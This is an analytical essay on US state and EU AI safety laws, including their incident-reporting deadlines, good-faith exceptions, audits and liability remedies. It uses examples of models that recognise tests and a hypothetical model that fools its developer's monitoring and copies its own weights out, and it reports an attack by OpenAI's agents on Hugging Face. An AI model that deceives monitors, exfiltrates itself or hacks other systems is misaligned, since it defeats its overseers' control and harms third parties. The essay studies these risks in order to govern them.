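Some experts share the general scepticism about the companies. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. Academics have less to gain from defending the companies, but they also have a more limited view of what happens inside them.

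Ordinary users who ask a chatbot for recipes or code soon learn how often it gets them wrong, and can adjust. But they can't learn from using it whether the company's biological-weapons filters are running, or whether the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. For that they depend on the developer or on outside experts, and in Anthropic's survey nearly three times as many Americans trusted independent experts as trusted AI companies.

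## How laws depend on what developers know

Regulators rarely run safety tests or read a developer's logs themselves, so they mostly depend on the company to tell them what it found. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that rely on this kind of reporting.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's law. AI changes so fast that early rules may turn out badly, but waiting leaves people unprotected. California therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

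The process has four steps, and a developer's ignorance can spoil any of them:

1. The developer tests its model. If the test is saturated or the model recognises it, the result may be wrong, and every later step relies on it.
2. The developer judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold. If it underestimates the model, it won't apply the stronger safeguards.
3. The developer publishes its safety framework and a summary of its results. It can sincerely describe a filter that isn't running.
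4. The developer reports serious incidents. It can't report one it hasn't noticed.

The regulator then acts on what it has received. A document still looks complete if there was a mistake at any of the first three steps. If the developer misses an incident, it files no document, and the regulator sees the same thing it would have seen if no incident had occurred.

### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

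SB 53 requires developers to explain how they set their capability thresholds but doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. A company that follows its framework therefore complies even if it set a threshold in the wrong place. If it doesn't follow the framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

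New York's RAISE Act is similar. The state's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

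All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The word "foreseeable" could excuse a developer that had no way to anticipate a danger. But courts usually ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, so a developer isn't excused just because it never considered the danger.

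### Honest mistakes

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule doesn't apply to a statement that a company made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". New York and Illinois have the same rule and exception.

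Sincerity alone isn't enough, because the company's statement must also be reasonable. Suppose a developer writes, and believes, that its biological-weapons filters cover every platform where people use its models, but the filters turn out to have been off on one platform for 11 months. Whether the statement was reasonable depends on what the developer did to check it, and sending a forbidden request through each platform would have been an easy check. SB 53 doesn't specify how much checking is enough, so courts may have to decide.

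Legislators added this exception late. A California State Assembly analysis lists it among the changes that made the bill milder, such as lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million. Without some exception, though, a developer could face a penalty for an honest estimate that later proved wrong, which would discourage developers from making estimates. In a comment on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader argues that even the present rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because it is safer for them to say nothing.

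The worry is justified for interviews and essays, which are voluntary, but less so for risk assessments, because large developers have to publish summaries of them. The rule might improve those summaries, because a risk range with reasons is harder to call misleading than an unqualified statement that the risk is low.

### When the reporting clock starts

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days "of discovering" it. New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from that reasonable belief. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours once a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

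The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a model deceives its developer's monitoring software and copies its own weights to an outside server. This greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody is in immediate danger. The table gives the company's deadline for notifying the authorities if it learns of the incident a week later, on 8 March, or two months later, on 1 May.

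| Rule | Time allowed | Notice due if found on 8 March | Notice due if found on 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 23 March (22 days after the incident) | 16 May (76 days) |
| New York | 72 hours | 11 March (10 days) | 4 May (64 days) |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 11 March (10 days) | 4 May (64 days) |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 13 March (12 days) | 6 May (66 days) |

New York's deadline brings the notice forward by 12 days compared with California's, while finding the incident after a week instead of two months brings it forward by 54 days. The frameworks must describe how a company identifies incidents, but none of the three states limits how long an incident may go unnoticed.

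New York's wording makes it harder for a company to ignore a warning. If a monitoring tool had flagged the copying on 15 March and staff had dismissed the alert, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 1 May. New York's attorney general could reply that the alert already contained enough facts for a reasonable belief, so the notice was due on 18 March. But a company with no monitoring tool would have had no alert to dismiss, so a deadline that depends on knowledge gives companies some reason not to monitor.

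The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception of a developer by its model counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so their laws probably would not have required a report either.

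Better definitions may take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody has settled which incidents are "critical". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 amended to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential data. This would require companies to look for attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

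### Europe and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act takes broadly the same approach as the American state laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the common core as assessing AI risks and disclosing how the developer manages them. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations, must also run evaluations, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

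These duties also depend on the developer's knowledge, but the European Commission has more power to check. Its AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

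The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a power to test is useful only if the agency has enough staff to use it. It was discussing a proposal for compulsory testing before each release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly slow them down.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

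- technical controls that monitor models and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor that checks the same thing
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

An auditor with this task might have found the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the auditor would have checked whether the controls were operating, not whether the company had a policy on them. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single method of testing.

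Auditors may also have no agreed standard to apply for their first month. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns.

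### Overstated abilities and understated risks

Older laws against misleading investors and customers also apply to AI companies. The simplest cases involve companies claiming abilities they don't have. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Those firms could easily have checked their claims, but a frontier developer that says its model can't help build a weapon may be unable to find out whether that is true.

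A company's liability for an honest mistake depends on where it made the statement. An investor who sues for fraud over an ordinary public statement generally has to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. Under the Securities Act of 1933, however, a company can be liable to investors for a material misstatement in a prospectus even if it believed the statement was true. Anthropic's share filing therefore exposes it to more risk from honest mistakes than its statements under SB 53, which are covered by the good-faith exception.

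Opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it was formed. A company that had tested thoroughly might therefore be safe writing "We believe the risk is very low," but the same sentence might be misleading if the company had only asked a few employees and hadn't told investors so.

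Consumer law covers what companies tell customers and the public, and regulators often don't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. The most important case so far about a frontier developer's understated risks is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the 31-page complaint also alleges misleading statements to consumers, and that Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly and that the suit singles it out for a problem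 every major developer has found.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Much of the case depends on what OpenAI knew or should have known. Bonta says OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June help his argument. OpenAI could answer that nobody had connected them, but a court may see that as carelessness. The suit also shows that California can pursue an incident under a general law even when its AI law didn't require a report.

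### Which remedy helps with which failure

A law can respond to developers' limited knowledge by requiring them to learn more, requiring them to disclose what they know, or relying less on what they know, but no single remedy does all three well.

| Remedy | What it helps with most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Wrong beliefs about whether safeguards are working | An auditor may check the paperwork and miss a dangerous model |
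| Evaluators inside the company | Results that the company hasn't disclosed | They depend on the company's cooperation |
| Whistleblower protection | Problems that staff know about and managers conceal | It can't reveal what nobody in the company has noticed |
| Safety cases | Confidence that goes beyond the evidence | A persuasive argument can rest on poor tests |
| Triggers based on computing power | Models whose abilities nobody has measured yet | Computing power is only a rough guide to ability |
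| Liability without proof of knowledge | Companies that choose not to look | Payment comes after the harm, and the company may be unable to pay |

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a late version of the bill, lets the auditor see unredacted documents, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and how well its internal controls work. This could expose a rule that nobody follows, but a company could still get a clean report if it follows a framework with badly chosen thresholds.

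California considered requiring annual audits but dropped the idea. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, the audits would have begun in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that without audits, the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California may still return to the idea. It has since created a process for validating AI auditors, and *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November the state recommended new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

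An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things that an annual audit would miss, such as staff disagreeing about a test before anyone writes the official account. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed how useful such access is, though the company decided what METR could publish. A law could give evaluators a right to send their findings to the regulator, so their access would depend less on the company's goodwill.

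Whistleblower protection costs little and can work quickly, but California's SB 53 covers few people. Its protections apply to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models and comes across a hidden safety problem might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead. The contractors who used Claude without its biological filters were well placed to notice what the model would answer, but they weren't Anthropic employees.

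A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear regulators in some countries require one before a plant can operate. Requiring one from AI developers could change what happens when they are unsure whether a model is safe. Under SB 53, a developer can publish a summary saying that its tests no longer rule out a dangerous ability and then release the model, if its own framework allows that. A regulator with the power to reject safety cases could refuse approval because of the same uncertainty, though it would still need experts who could tell whether an argument was sound or just well written.

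Computing power has the advantage that a developer knows it before training begins. Engineers often estimate it with a simple rule:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For a model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, the answer is 6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's line and below the American states'. With twice as many tokens, it would be above both. (The rule assumes that the network uses all its weights on every token.) A developer can know that the law applies without testing the finished model. But if a rival used a better training method to match the larger model's abilities with half the computing power, its model could be just as dangerous and still fall below the American states' line. SB 53 partly addresses this by having California's Department of Technology review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

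Strict liability, which doesn't require proof that a company knew about the harm, changes the company's incentive to look for problems. Suppose better monitoring would cost $10 million a year and cut the expected harm to other people from $40 million to $15 million. A company that pays only for harm it knew about and concealed has little financial reason to buy the monitoring, which might also uncover incidents it would have to report. A company that pays for all the harm it causes would buy it, because its expected costs would fall from $40 million to $25 million, including the monitoring.

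Strict liability works best for harms like the Hugging Face attack, where the victim is identifiable and the developer can afford to pay. It works badly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer and for harms that nobody can trace to a particular model. It is also unpopular with the industry. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators traded away liability provisions in SB 53 after technology companies lobbied against the bill.

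### Should laws depend less on developers?

Some critics think most of these remedies miss the causes of accidents. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a commentary on the proposals that followed the Hugging Face attack, argues that audits, embedded evaluators and a legal duty of care don't address the engineering mistakes that let OpenAI's agents escape. It quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". It also suggests that large developers like such rules because smaller rivals would struggle to pay to comply with them.

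A law could require isolation for dangerous tests and an automatic stop when an agent reaches the internet, and neither rule would depend on anyone understanding the model. Such rules are compatible with audits, since an audit that covers technical controls can also examine isolation. The concern about small rivals is weaker for the state laws, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

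A broader objection is that governments should spend less effort on developers and more on everyone else. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They therefore urge institutional reform, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

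Resilience is especially attractive when developers don't know what their models can do. A hospital that keeps offline backups can recover from an attack whether or not the developer predicted it, and whether the attacker used an American model or a freely downloadable Chinese one. The Hugging Face case supports this argument, because the victim caught the attack before the developer did.

OpenAI makes a similar argument. The L.A. Times quotes an essay in which Altman and Pachocki compare AI safeguards with better roads and seat-belt laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because governments also recall cars with faulty brakes. A company that causes a risk has an obvious interest in persuading others to pay for protection against it.

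Resilience can't fully replace disclosure either, because defenders need some idea of what to prepare for. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that when OpenAI announced its role in the attack, it said it was publishing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. Hugging Face could spot an intruder in its own systems without that information. But other companies would have had trouble preparing for the same methods if OpenAI had not known about the attack or had kept quiet.
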